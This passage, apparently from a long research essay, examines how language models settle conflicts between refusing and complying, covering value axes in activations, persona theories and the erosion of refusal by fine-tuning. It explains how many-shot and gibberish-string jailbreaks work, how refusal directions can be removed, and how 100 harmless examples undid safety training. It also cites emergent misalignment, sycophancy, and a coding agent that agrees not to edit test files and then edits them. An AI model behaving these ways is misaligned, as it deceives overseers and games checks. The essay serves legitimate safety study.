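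Suppose that "terrible" leads the listener to infer one star with a probability of 0.9 and an average of 1.1 stars, while for "not amazing" the probability is 0.4 and the average is 1.8. This example omits the third term and sets α to 4. With weights of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness, the utility is 0.14 for "terrible" and −0.37 for "not amazing", so "terrible" is almost eight times as likely. If the replies keep the same meanings but the weights change to 0.3 and 0.7, the utilities become 0.74 and 0.99, and "not amazing" is 2.7 times as likely as "terrible".

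To estimate the weights, Murthy and colleagues recorded which of eight replies each model chose for each rating. They separately asked questions such as whether a speaker who gave the cake one star thought it was "not amazing", to measure what the words mean to the model, much as a solo baseline measures a tendency's strength. Reasoning models generally chose replies that projected more honesty and less kindness than models without reasoning did. Telling models to be informative or kind shifted their weights in the expected direction, and more sharply than the same instruction shifted people's. When told to make the listener feel good, the models chose like a speaker who cares more about seeming kind than about being kind or informative. The researchers propose this pattern as a signature of sycophancy.

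They also tracked the weights while training versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of preference feedback, using two algorithms with each set. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The dataset that emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight on information, while the one that emphasizes harmlessness led to a higher weight on kindness. But the starting model mattered more than the feedback or the algorithm. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama with both datasets.

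Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the difference between them may not come from pretraining alone. The estimates also assume that words keep the same meaning for a model throughout training. If training changed what "not amazing" implies to a model, this would look like a change in weights unless the researchers measured the meanings again at each stage.

### One axis for many conflicts

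Weights estimated from behaviour can't show whether different conflicts share anything inside the network. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for a shared structure in the activations of five models. They give each value i a loading λᵢ, a fixed number or short list of numbers, and predict the outcome of a conflict between values i and j with the margin

m(i, j) = (λᵢ − λⱼ) · A · h

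Here h is the model's activations, adjusted to a common scale, and A reduces them to a few numbers that all conflicts share. In the simplest version, A · h is a single number z, the activations' position along one axis. A positive margin predicts that the response will favour i.

Margins add up because the middle value cancels:

m(i, j) + m(j, k) = (λᵢ − λⱼ + λⱼ − λₖ) · A · h = m(i, k)

Suppose the loadings are 0.4 for privacy, 0.1 for honesty and −0.5 for helpfulness. The product of a value's loading and z is its potential:

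| Value | Loading | Potential if z = 2 | Potential if z = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Honesty | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Helpfulness | −0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

If z is 2, privacy outweighs honesty by 0.6 and honesty outweighs helpfulness by 1.2, so privacy outweighs helpfulness by 1.8. If z is −2, every margin changes sign and helpfulness comes first. With a single axis, the loadings therefore rank the values in one order or its exact reverse, depending on the activations.

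The formula guarantees that margins add up, so a meaningful test must check whether loadings learned from some conflicts predict the outcomes of others. Che and Wu wrote 379 requests covering ten values in sixteen conflicting pairs. In one, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest above the front door tonight, which sets helpfulness against harmlessness. The system prompt prioritized one value in some runs and the other in the rest. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well each response preserved each of the two values, and the outcome was the difference between the scores.

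For each pair of values, the researchers found the direction in the activations that best predicted the outcome. They then extracted the axis these directions had most in common and fitted one loading per value. To test a pair, they excluded its outcomes from every step and built its direction from the other pairs. They scored predictions by AUROC, the probability that a readout ranks a random response that broke the stated priority above a random one that respected it. The averages for the five models ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. Predictions were better for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy than for conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy.

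These readouts used activations from the whole response, so they may detect what the model wrote rather than what caused the model to write it. But in three sizes of Qwen2.5, the shared axis also predicted outcomes from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that used only the text, though this test used outcomes from the target pair to calibrate the prediction.

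Steering provides evidence that the axis can affect the outcome. In Qwen2.5-7B, Che and Wu set the activations' position along a direction to a fixed value, high in some runs and low in others. Directions built without outcomes from the pair being tested shifted the judged result as intended in all eight pairs. The difference between high and low averaged 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions. The text remained almost as coherent as under random steering.

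This is better evidence for P4 than the instruction conflicts, where probes often failed to transfer between categories. But the axis may just run from "help" to "protect". All nine pairs that set helpfulness or autonomy against another value had projections onto it of 0.33 to 0.65, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. Pairs of protective values had projections of 0 to 0.32. Seven of the eight pairs in the steering test also had helpfulness or autonomy on one side, and steering moved the eighth, honesty against wellbeing, only a little. Those seven may be versions of one conflict, between doing what the user wants and holding back.

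The directions were also largely interchangeable. In 86% of cases, a direction fitted to one pair shifted another pair by more than 10 points, and the general axis worked about as well as each pair's own direction (52.1 points against 50.4). An arbiter shared by many conflicts could produce this result, but so could a general push towards caution. Removing the refusal direction left most of the predictive signal in Qwen2.5-7B, so the axis is not just the refusal direction.

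Predictions were less reliable for finer distinctions between values. When Che and Wu used only ten pairs to predict new ones, they ranked honesty and privacy in the wrong order in 88% of resampled datasets for Qwen2.5-14B. Privacy appeared in only one of the ten pairs, and adding six pairs of protective values helped. Such predictions should eventually be possible if a network keeps one consistent weight for each value, but so far they work best where a single contrast between helping and protecting is enough.

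P3 is also open, because steering towards protection may just strengthen every protective tendency. Che and Wu steered the model only on conflicts, and say that further causal tests are needed to identify the mechanism it normally uses. One could be the missing solo baseline, which would show whether the same steering makes the model hesitate over a request that puts no value at risk, such as one for a bread recipe. Another could be to steer the model on conflicts such as honesty against privacy, where a general push towards caution should favour neither side.

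## Rival explanations that need no contest

A general push towards caution could explain much of what Che and Wu found, with no need for an arbiter. Other explanations also don't require competing tendencies. Suppose someone asks a model how to open a lock without its key. The message could have come from an apprentice locksmith or a burglar. If the model helps in 70% of its replies and refuses in the rest, two tendencies may be competing, or the model may estimate the chance of an apprentice at about 70%.

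### Uncertainty in place of conflict

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a formula. Let c be the hypothesis that the model should answer as a particular character, such as a psychopath, and c′ the hypothesis that it should answer as it usually does. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

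log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the log posterior odds, which measure how strongly the model favours c over c′ given the prompt. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which measure the same preference before the prompt. The second is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better c explains the prompt than c′ does.

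To test the formula, the researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular character would, then asked it whether various statements were things it would say. The five characters were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The in-character answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a habit of agreeing could not produce the results. The researchers also steered the model along the difference between its average activations for in-character and out-of-character answers.

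In their account, examples and steering affect different terms. Each example is evidence for the character, so it raises the likelihood ratio, though by less and less as examples accumulate. Steering pushes by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so it acts like a change in the prior. With N examples and steering of strength m, the formula becomes

log posterior odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

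where b is the log prior odds without steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, γ scales the evidence from the examples, and α determines how quickly further examples lose value.

As either the number of examples or the steering strength increased, the model's answers followed the S-shaped curve that addition in log-odds predicts. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to average answers, then predicted the answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Their predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at r = 0.98, averaged over the five characters. The correlation was the same for Llama-3.1-70B, although that model needed far fewer examples to adopt a character.

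Examples and steering can each have little effect alone but a large effect together. Let a = 1, b = −5, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N examples count as √N. Without either, the log-odds are −5 and the model answers in character 0.7% of the time. Nine examples alone, or steering of strength 3 alone, raise the log-odds to −2, which gives 12%. Together they raise the log-odds to 1, which gives 73%.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the character becomes more likely than not:

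N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In this example, N* is 25 without steering and 4 with it. The predicted crossing points correlated with the observed ones at r = 0.97. In many-shot jailbreaking, attackers fill a prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving. The attack relies on such a crossing, and the formula estimates how many examples it needs.

The model fits only a limited range. Under very strong steering, the answers drifted to a 50/50 split between yes and no, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. The high correlations are also weaker evidence for the model than they look, because most of the held-out steering strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and almost any smooth S-shaped curve would predict the results there well.

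### Is the dispute only about words?

When a model can only answer yes or no, the log-odds are the margin between the two scores. In log form, Bayes' rule also compares two sums, log p(c) + log p(x | c) for the character and the corresponding sum for the usual assistant, and favors the larger. This has the same form as the additive model with both weights at 1. The worked example uses the same arithmetic as the role-play jailbreak whose two parts each lowered the margin by 3. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore good evidence of addition, but it can't show whether the model adds evidence or the strengths of tendencies.

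With a third possible reply, the two accounts make different predictions. An uncertain model averages the probabilities of the replies that each character would give, and this averaging is the starting point of the theory that Bigelow and colleagues use. Competing tendencies add to the scores instead, which multiplies the probabilities before softmax makes them sum to 1 again. Suppose a cautious and an obliging character are equally likely, or that the corresponding tendencies have equal weight:

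| | Refuse | Help partly | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious alone | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Obliging alone | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Probabilities averaged | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Scores added | 32% | 36% | 32% |

When the scores add, partial help becomes more likely because neither side strongly opposes it. By contrast, an uncertain model should offer partial help no more often than the two characters do separately. Bigelow and colleagues list the restriction to two-sided concepts as a limitation of their work. They tried one task with three labels but measured only how often the model chose the label the examples favoured, so nobody has yet used their method to look for extra compromises.

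Another test would add a note to the prompt saying that the example answers were chosen by coin flip. Answers chosen this way are not evidence about the character, so a model that uses the examples to infer the character should ignore them, while a tendency to copy should persist. A control note of the same length on an unrelated subject would show how much any interruption weakens copying.

Some inferences are themselves a kind of arbitration. Suppose a system prompt asks for JSON, the user asks for prose, and the model learns that the user is a trainee with no say over formats. The model's estimate of who is in charge could settle the conflict while leaving the model just as ready to follow either instruction alone, as P3 requires. An estimate of the character, by contrast, also affects solo behaviour. Steering towards the psychopath character changed the answers even when the prompt contained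 no examples, so it shifted a solo baseline.

### Selecting a persona

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea of an inferred character to AI assistants in general. A network that predicts novels, speeches and forum discussions has to model the people in them, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training refines one of these, the Assistant, and users interact mainly with that character. To predict what an AI assistant will do in a given situation, one should ask what the Assistant, as the network represents it, would do.

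*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends without changing persona, because persona and situation together predict behaviour. On this view, when a model refuses one request and grants a similar one, the same persona may be responding differently to two situations, and the model need not contain two tendencies.

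According to Marks and colleagues, every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to put security holes into code also begins to express a wish to harm people. A programmer who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. A contest between a coding habit and a tendency to be harmless would not obviously explain why the change extends beyond code.

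If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues explain that writing such code on request shows only a willingness to follow instructions. This result distinguishes the two accounts less well than the first result does, because tendencies depend on context and a model trained on such requests may simply learn to write insecure code when asked.

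Research on activations supports the idea that a repertoire exists before the Assistant does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found activation directions for four character traits within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. These directions remained largely effective for steering the finished model. Later training, mostly preference training, suppressed the expression of the traits but did not erase the directions. However, this would also follow from a contest account if training weakened some tendencies without removing them.

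The persona account has more difficulty explaining behaviour that resembles no character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was combining incompatible beliefs about the Assistant: that it knows arithmetic, and that it says "No" to easy yes-or-no questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. A contest account would have to assume only that a habit of opening with "No" beat the right answer at the first word.

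Marks and colleagues treat some jailbreaks in a similar way. Certain strings of near-gibberish make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to believe that the network models the Assistant as more obliging towards people who type gibberish. They propose that the string impairs the network's portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk would change how a character behaves. That may be right, but if every lapse can count as a bad portrayal of the right character, few observations could refute the account. Testing it would require specifying in advance which inputs impair the portrayal and which change the character.

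The persona account also allows for an arbiter. In what Marks and colleagues call the router view, later training adds a simple mechanism that selects which persona the network enacts. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, for example, the mechanism could select whichever persona held the user's attention, even if no persona had that aim. Intervening on the router would change which persona appears without changing how any persona behaves, which comes close to P3. In the opposing "operating system" view, the network only simulates the Assistant and has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues do not claim to know which view is right.

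How far a change spreads could help show whether a model has a new persona or only a new weighting. Suppose steering reverses the usual outcome when instructions to write JSON conflict with instructions to write prose. If it also alters the model's opinions, tone and answers to questions about itself, it has probably changed the persona. If it affects only conflicts between instructions, the persona account adds little.

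### Tendencies with no separate place

The persona account moves the contest to the level of whole characters. Entanglement threatens P1 more directly, because it implies that the network does not store refusing and complying separately. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety has its own subspace in five models from the Llama and Qwen families. A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few directions, just as combining two directions on a floor can reach any point on it. Earlier researchers had hoped to find a safety subspace and protect it during further training.

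To find candidates, the researchers subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version and identified the directions in which they differed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 unsafe answers, and kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for the unsafe answers than for the maths.

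Instead, the top directions tended to make both kinds of training more effective than random directions did, though the advantage was sometimes small. In Llama-3.2 1B, training on the unsafe answers raised a harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale of 1 to 5. When the researchers kept three-quarters of the directions, the score reached 3.66 with the top directions and 3.55 with random ones. In a small Qwen model, the corresponding scores were 1.90 and 1.92, so the top directions had no advantage.

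The researchers also tried to filter out harm. They mixed in enough unsafe answers to make up a fifth of the maths data, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the top directions. The model became less harmful but also worse at maths. Removing the top directions lowered maths performance more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. Of the pairs tested in another comparison, harmful training and safety training never overlapped most and sometimes overlapped least. Harmful and helpful prompts also produced activations in overlapping regions.

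If this entanglement extends to refusing and complying, no intervention along such directions could weaken one and spare the other. But the experiments tested skill at maths rather than the tendency to comply, and the maths and the harmful answers in the mixed data were both newly learned in one training run. Removing part of that run's effect will weaken both. This doesn't show that refusal and compliance, which the model had already learned, are inseparable.

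Overlapping regions can also differ along a single direction. If two crowds fill the same hall but one stands slightly further north on average, a person's position is still some evidence of which crowd they belong to. Similarly, harmful and harmless prompts can share a subspace even though Arditi and colleagues found a direction whose removal largely disabled refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore have good evidence against a safety compartment that developers could seal off, but much weaker evidence against P1.

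If refusal and compliance are entangled, any intervention that weakens refusal should also change compliance, however strong or weak the intervention is. Finding one intervention that weakens refusal without changing compliance, and another that does the reverse, would be strong evidence against entanglement.

### The talker and the doer

Anthropic researchers set out the persona account and ask whether the Assistant is the source of all of an AI system's goal-directed behavior. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, answers that in current models it does not seem to be. Yudkowsky based this on using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and thought that a recent incident with AI agents fitted it. In both models, the part that talks to the user, which seems eager to obey and apologizes for its lapses, did not appear to control the part that writes code or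 prose.

Yudkowsky compares the part of a model that talks to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg spent months reassuring the Soviet government about German troop movements, probably in good faith, and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. He had not planned the attack, and Berlin had hardly consulted his embassy in deciding on it, so the embassy's friendliness was poor evidence of what Germany would do. Similarly, a model's apology may be as sincere as such an apology can be and still not affect the next program the model writes.

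This challenges both P2 and P4. Suppose a user tells a coding agent not to edit the test files, and the agent agrees but then edits them. If the tendency to obey was active during the conversation but not during the editing, there was no contest when the agent broke the rule. An arbiter that settled conflicts in conversation would also have had no part in the edits.

Some of the evidence on instruction conflicts fits this picture. Gemma-4-31B could recognize that a request for French broke its English-only rule, yet it wrote French anyway. But the rule may instead have been active while the model wrote and lost to a stronger tendency. Researchers could apply the test for P2 to the coding agent by removing the effect of the user's instruction while it edits. On Yudkowsky's account, this should not change the margin for touching the test files. To test P4, researchers could take an intervention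 that makes a model respect instructions in conversation and apply it unchanged while the model writes code.

One reply is that nothing persistent stands behind a model's outputs. A language model computes one token at a time. Apart from its weights, it carries forward only the text so far and the intermediate results computed from that text, which it can access through attention. A hidden planner would have to reconstruct its plans at every token or leave itself messages in the output, while still producing text that training rewards. It isn't clear why training would favour such an awkward arrangement.

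This reply is a stronger objection to a hidden planner than to the claim about control. Weights do persist, and training on long tasks can reward dispositions that keep a model working towards a result over thousands of tokens, with no plan stored anywhere. Without the picture of two persistent parts, Yudkowsky's claim is that a model with one set of weights behaves obediently when it produces conversation and less obediently when it produces code, which is close to mismatched generalization.

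The split cannot be complete, since some dispositions carry over from conversation to other text. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote that the coin came up heads, which selected the harmless problem, 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. The preference appeared across many versions of the test, including ones that swapped heads and tails, while the base model generally gave the two results similar probabilities. The trained model thus showed the Assistant's preference even when writing as the user.

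Other dispositions seem to depend on the setting. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file instead of writing a poem. Neither experiment tested a model working as an agent, so they don't show which of a model's dispositions affect the code it writes.

### Can any policy be told as a contest?

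A sceptic might grant all of this and still object that "contest" is only a way of speaking, because one can describe any policy (a rule that assigns behaviour to inputs) as a contest. Let m(x) be the margin by which a model favours refusing over complying on input x. If we call any function g(x) the strength of complying and m(x) + g(x) the strength of refusing, the difference is always m(x), whatever the network does inside. A margin of 1 could come from strengths of 4 and 3, or of 104 and 103. Since this description fits every possible behaviour, it doesn't explain why a model behaves one way rather than another.

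The persona account is open to the same complaint. *R$^2$A* (2026) describes behaviour as the selection of a persona followed by its realization. In simplified form, the probability of a reply y to an input x is

p(y | x) = Σ q(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where q(z | x) is the probability of selecting persona z, P(y | x, z) is the probability that this persona gives the reply, and the sum runs over all personas. The paper notes that this is a functional decomposition, which does not require separate modules. In fact, the formula can fit any model. With only one persona, realization does all the work, and with a separate persona for every possible reply, selection does.

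Once researchers have solo baselines, which measure each tendency alone, they can no longer choose g(x) to suit the result. If an intervention then reverses the outcome without changing either measurement, a change in strength cannot explain the reversal.

The measurements have to be graded, however, or a device with no competing tendencies can pass the test. Consider a thermostat that heats a room whenever the temperature is below its setting, and define its margin as the setting minus the temperature. Someone lowers the setting from 20 °C to 18 °C:

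| Room temperature | Margin before | Margin after | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 15 | 13 | Stays on |
| 19 °C | 1 | −1 | Switches off |
| 30 °C | −10 | −12 | Stays off |

An observer who records only whether the heating is on would see a change only in the borderline case, which looks just like P3. But the margin moved by 2 in every case, whereas a change in arbitration would leave the margins in the clear cases at 15 and −10. Similarly, a model with a single estimate of harm and a threshold for refusing would change its response to doubtful requests while still refusing blunt harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

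A model could still pass the graded test by memorizing what to do in particular conflicts, so researchers also have to try an intervention on conflicts that differ in more than wording from the ones they used to build it.

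## What ordinary fine-tuning changes

Researchers mostly test explanations like these by editing a model's activations while it runs, but developers usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. Most of these examples show the model solving a maths problem, answering a customer or declining a harmful request, and aren't designed to create a conflict. Fine-tuning on them can still change which tendency prevails when two conflict. For example, a chat model that a company fine-tunes on polite answers to its customers might start answering harmful requests that it used to refuse.

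The training may have impaired the model's detection of harm, the route by which detection triggers refusal, or the tendency to refuse in general. It may also have changed a general rule for choosing between tendencies. Each change would leave a different trace:

| What training changed | Telling harmful requests from harmless ones | Refusing blunt harmful requests | Refusing for other reasons, such as missing information | Unrelated conflicts, such as JSON against prose |
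|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of harm | Worse | Less often | Same | Same |
| Route from detection to refusal | Same | Less often | Same | Same |
| Strength of refusal in general | Same | Less often | Less often | Same |
| General rule for choosing | Same | Same | Same | Different |

A stronger tendency to comply would look much like weaker refusal, except that the model's scores for complying with harmless requests would also rise. Damage to detection or to the route lowers the strength of refusal, s(refuse). Arbitration would change only if the model had a new rule for choosing between the tendencies.

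### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small transformers whose abilities they could control. They trained a model to count how often each of the letters a, b and c occurs in a string, with b very rare in the training data, and then fine-tuned it to count only b. In the fine-tuning strings, b always occurred exactly one more time than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

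The model learned this shortcut and counted b's correctly only in strings with the same pattern. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, it could count a's again but did worse at the new task. A probe could still read the number of a's from the model's activations. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, meaning a small, local change on top of an intact ability. The effect was weaker at a higher learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step.

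They found something similar in small story-writing models that they fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. Two of these models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the two models reached 44% and 56%, while the model pretrained without twists reached 31%.

This helps explain why suppressed behaviour can return so quickly. But it isn't evidence for P2, because an ability that survives in the network may contribute nothing to the output. The counting experiment also had no conflicts between tasks, since a marker at the start of each string indicated the task.

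*JailbreakLens* (2024) suggests the same for larger models. It compared Llama with Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of Llama, and found that the attention heads most involved in refusing and in answering affirmatively were largely the same in both models. Instruction tuning could still have made those heads stronger or weaker.

Preference training also makes small changes, but they are not local. Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training that needs no reward model, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). Earlier work had attributed DPO's effect on toxic language to reduced activity in a few "toxic neurons" in the MLP blocks. Yang and colleagues tested this in four models by setting the toxic neurons in the untuned model to their activity levels after DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO had lowered a toxicity score from 0.50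 to 0.24, but changing only these neurons lowered it to 0.49. Across the four models, the toxic neurons explained 2.5% to 24% of the reduction.

The rest came from slight shifts throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO, and the others contributed more. If 55 of every 100 neurons moved one unit away from toxicity and 45 moved one unit towards it, the net change would be only ten units. Patching just the neurons that had moved away from toxicity reduced it almost as much as DPO did in two models and more than DPO did in the other two. This is less surprising given that the researchers had selected those neurons for moving in that direction. These results fit the additive model, in which many small contributions are summed, better than a model in which DPO retrained a single component to choose between toxic and clean language.

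### Many-shot curves before and after safety training

A contest between refusing and copying gives a better view of what safety training changes. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, ran many-shot jailbreaks with up to hundreds of examples of misbehaviour. They then measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer, which is 0 if the answer is certain and rises as it becomes less probable. After n examples, it followed the formula

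NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

where C sets the starting point, α determines how quickly the examples take effect, and K is a floor. If K is 0, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic scales, with a slope of −α.

Anil and colleagues tracked these curves during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards helpful and harmless answers. The starting point rose, but α did not fall. Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. After 64 examples the NLL is 1, so the harmful answer has a probability of 37%. If training doubles C, an attacker needs 256 examples to reach the same probability. After this kind of safety training, the attack needs more examples but still works.

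The curves show that the model went on learning from the examples, but not which term of the margin had changed. They don't establish that the training made refusal stronger and left the weight of the examples alone, because α describes the NLL, not the margin. In the numerical example, doubling C adds 8 to the NLL after one example and only 1 after 64, whereas a constant addition to the strength of refusal would add about the same amount in both cases.

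*Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula that does separate the terms. Like the Bayesian model of steering, it combines a prior with evidence from the examples. Suppose each example is five times as probable from a harmful assistant as from a harmless one. If the prior odds of a harmful assistant are 1 to 25, two examples make the odds even. If training lowers the prior odds to 1 to 3,125, it takes five. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that alignment had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not reduced how readily the model learned it from examples.

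A lower prior also affects the model's answers when there are no examples, so it is a change in strength. The two formulas predict different amounts of protection from it. In the Bayesian formula, safety training adds a fixed number to the examples an attacker needs, while in the power law it multiplies that number. Both formulas fit the data almost equally well. In small models after supervised fine-tuning, the best Bayesian formula had a typical error of 4.2% and the power law 4.3%.

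Training may be able to change the slope. Anil and colleagues also tried training on the attacks themselves, paired with harmless answers, and again only the starting point moved. But in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) made the slope much flatter in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in some tests it disappeared. They used about 4,000 training examples, which included attacks with good final answers as well as ordinary conversations. After 48 examples of an assistant insulting its user, the original model gave an acceptable reply at most 4% of the time, and the fine-tuned model at least 97% of the time. The fine-tuned model could still learn the harmless task of labeling digits as odd or even from examples.

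Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked because some of the attacks used made-up labels for the user and the assistant. The length of the attacks may matter too. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 65 examples and tested up to 48, while Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 and tested up to 30. The flat slope may hold only for lengths the model has seen in training. But both experiments trained models on conflicts. For safety training without such conflicts, the evidence still favours a change in the starting point alone.

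### A hundred harmless examples

Fine-tuning can also destroy refusal by accident. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave copies of each some extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests with refusals. They then trained all the weights on 100 ordinary instructions and answers from a public dataset called Alpaca, with no harmful requests and no refusals. Before and after this training, they measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and how well it did on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

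| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

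Guo and colleagues stress that the training weakened refusal much more than general ability. That is fair for Qwen, but Llama's MMLU score fell by 14 to 16 points, so the training damaged more than refusal in that model.

Fine-tuning can damage safety even without examples that push the weights in directions that conflict with it, though such examples can make the damage worse. An earlier explanation blamed a few unusual examples of this kind. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples with the least conflict, the Llama models still gave unsafe answers to 53% to 71% of the harmful requests. A Llama model that had learned to refuse through DPO was no safer, with unsafe answers rising from 0% to 67%.

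The researchers computed the margin between the scores for refusal words and compliance words at each layer of the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples. Before the harmless training, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. Afterwards, the refusal score still climbed through the layers, but the compliance score climbed earlier and higher. This suggests that refusal was still active when compliance outscored it, as P2 requires. Removing refusal and checking the margin would be a stricter test.

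Guo and colleagues explain the collapse by a narrow and fragile route to refusal near the output. Part of their evidence is sharpness, which measures how much a small change in the weights can affect a result. If training moves the weights a distance δ in the most sensitive direction, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rises by about

½ · λ · δ²

where λ is the sharpness. After the harmless training, λ for refusal was 11.2 times as high in part of the last layer's MLP block. For science questions, which the researchers used as a comparison, it was only 1.2 times as high.

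These figures may be a result of the collapse more than an explanation for it. The researchers calculated λ from how strongly the log probability of a refusal responds to changes in the weights. It hardly responds when a refusal is almost certain and responds much more when a refusal becomes improbable. Any model that stops refusing should therefore show higher sharpness for refusal, whatever made it stop. Accuracy on the science questions fell only from 90.9% to 77.4%, so one would expect a smaller rise in sharpness there.

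Two attempts at prevention also cast doubt on sharpness as the main cause. When trained with a method that seeks low sharpness, the Llama models still gave unsafe answers to 42% to 78% of the harmful requests. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, the figure was 2% to 25%. Limiting the size of the update seems to have mattered more than reducing sharpness. However, LoRA's protection weakened with more data, and after 5,000 harmless examples the figure was 31% to 59%.

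The researchers then used activation patching to locate the change. They ran the safe model and the damaged one on the same harmful request, and copied the residual stream at the last position from the safe model to the damaged one, one layer at a time. Copying it after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original margin, but hardly any computation remains at that point, so the patch would restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage was. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Patching there restored less, so the remaining layers of the damaged model must still have pushed the output towards compliance, through either their own altered weights or the unpatched activations at other positions.

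Refusal was easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without any further training, starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. This fits the wrapper idea, but a refusal is also the natural continuation of an apology, even for a model that hasn't recognized the harm. The tests of general ability run after refusal was restored would not show whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

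### Does "routing" mean arbitration?

As in the earlier study of political censorship, "routing" covers anything between detecting a topic and responding to it. It need not refer to a component that directs each request to a refusal or an answer. Weakening that route lowers s(refuse) but does not necessarily change the weights a and b.

Guo and colleagues' measurements look even more like the result of a stronger competing tendency. Training on a hundred good answers to ordinary requests teaches the model to comply, and the compliance score did rise above the refusal score. A higher s(comply) would be enough to reverse the outcome, with no change in how the model chooses.

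Testing harmless requests could show which explanation is right. Suppose fine-tuning moves the margin for harmful requests from 5 to −3, a shift of 8 towards compliance. If it also moves the margin for harmless requests from −6 to −14, compliance has probably become stronger in general. If that margin stays at −6, something more specific to harmful requests has changed. This could be the detection of harm, the route to refusal or the weighting, and the other traces in the table of possible changes would help to distinguish them. A new general rule should also change how the model chooses between JSON and prose, but Guo and colleagues did not test such conflicts.

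### Caution that overrides the evidence

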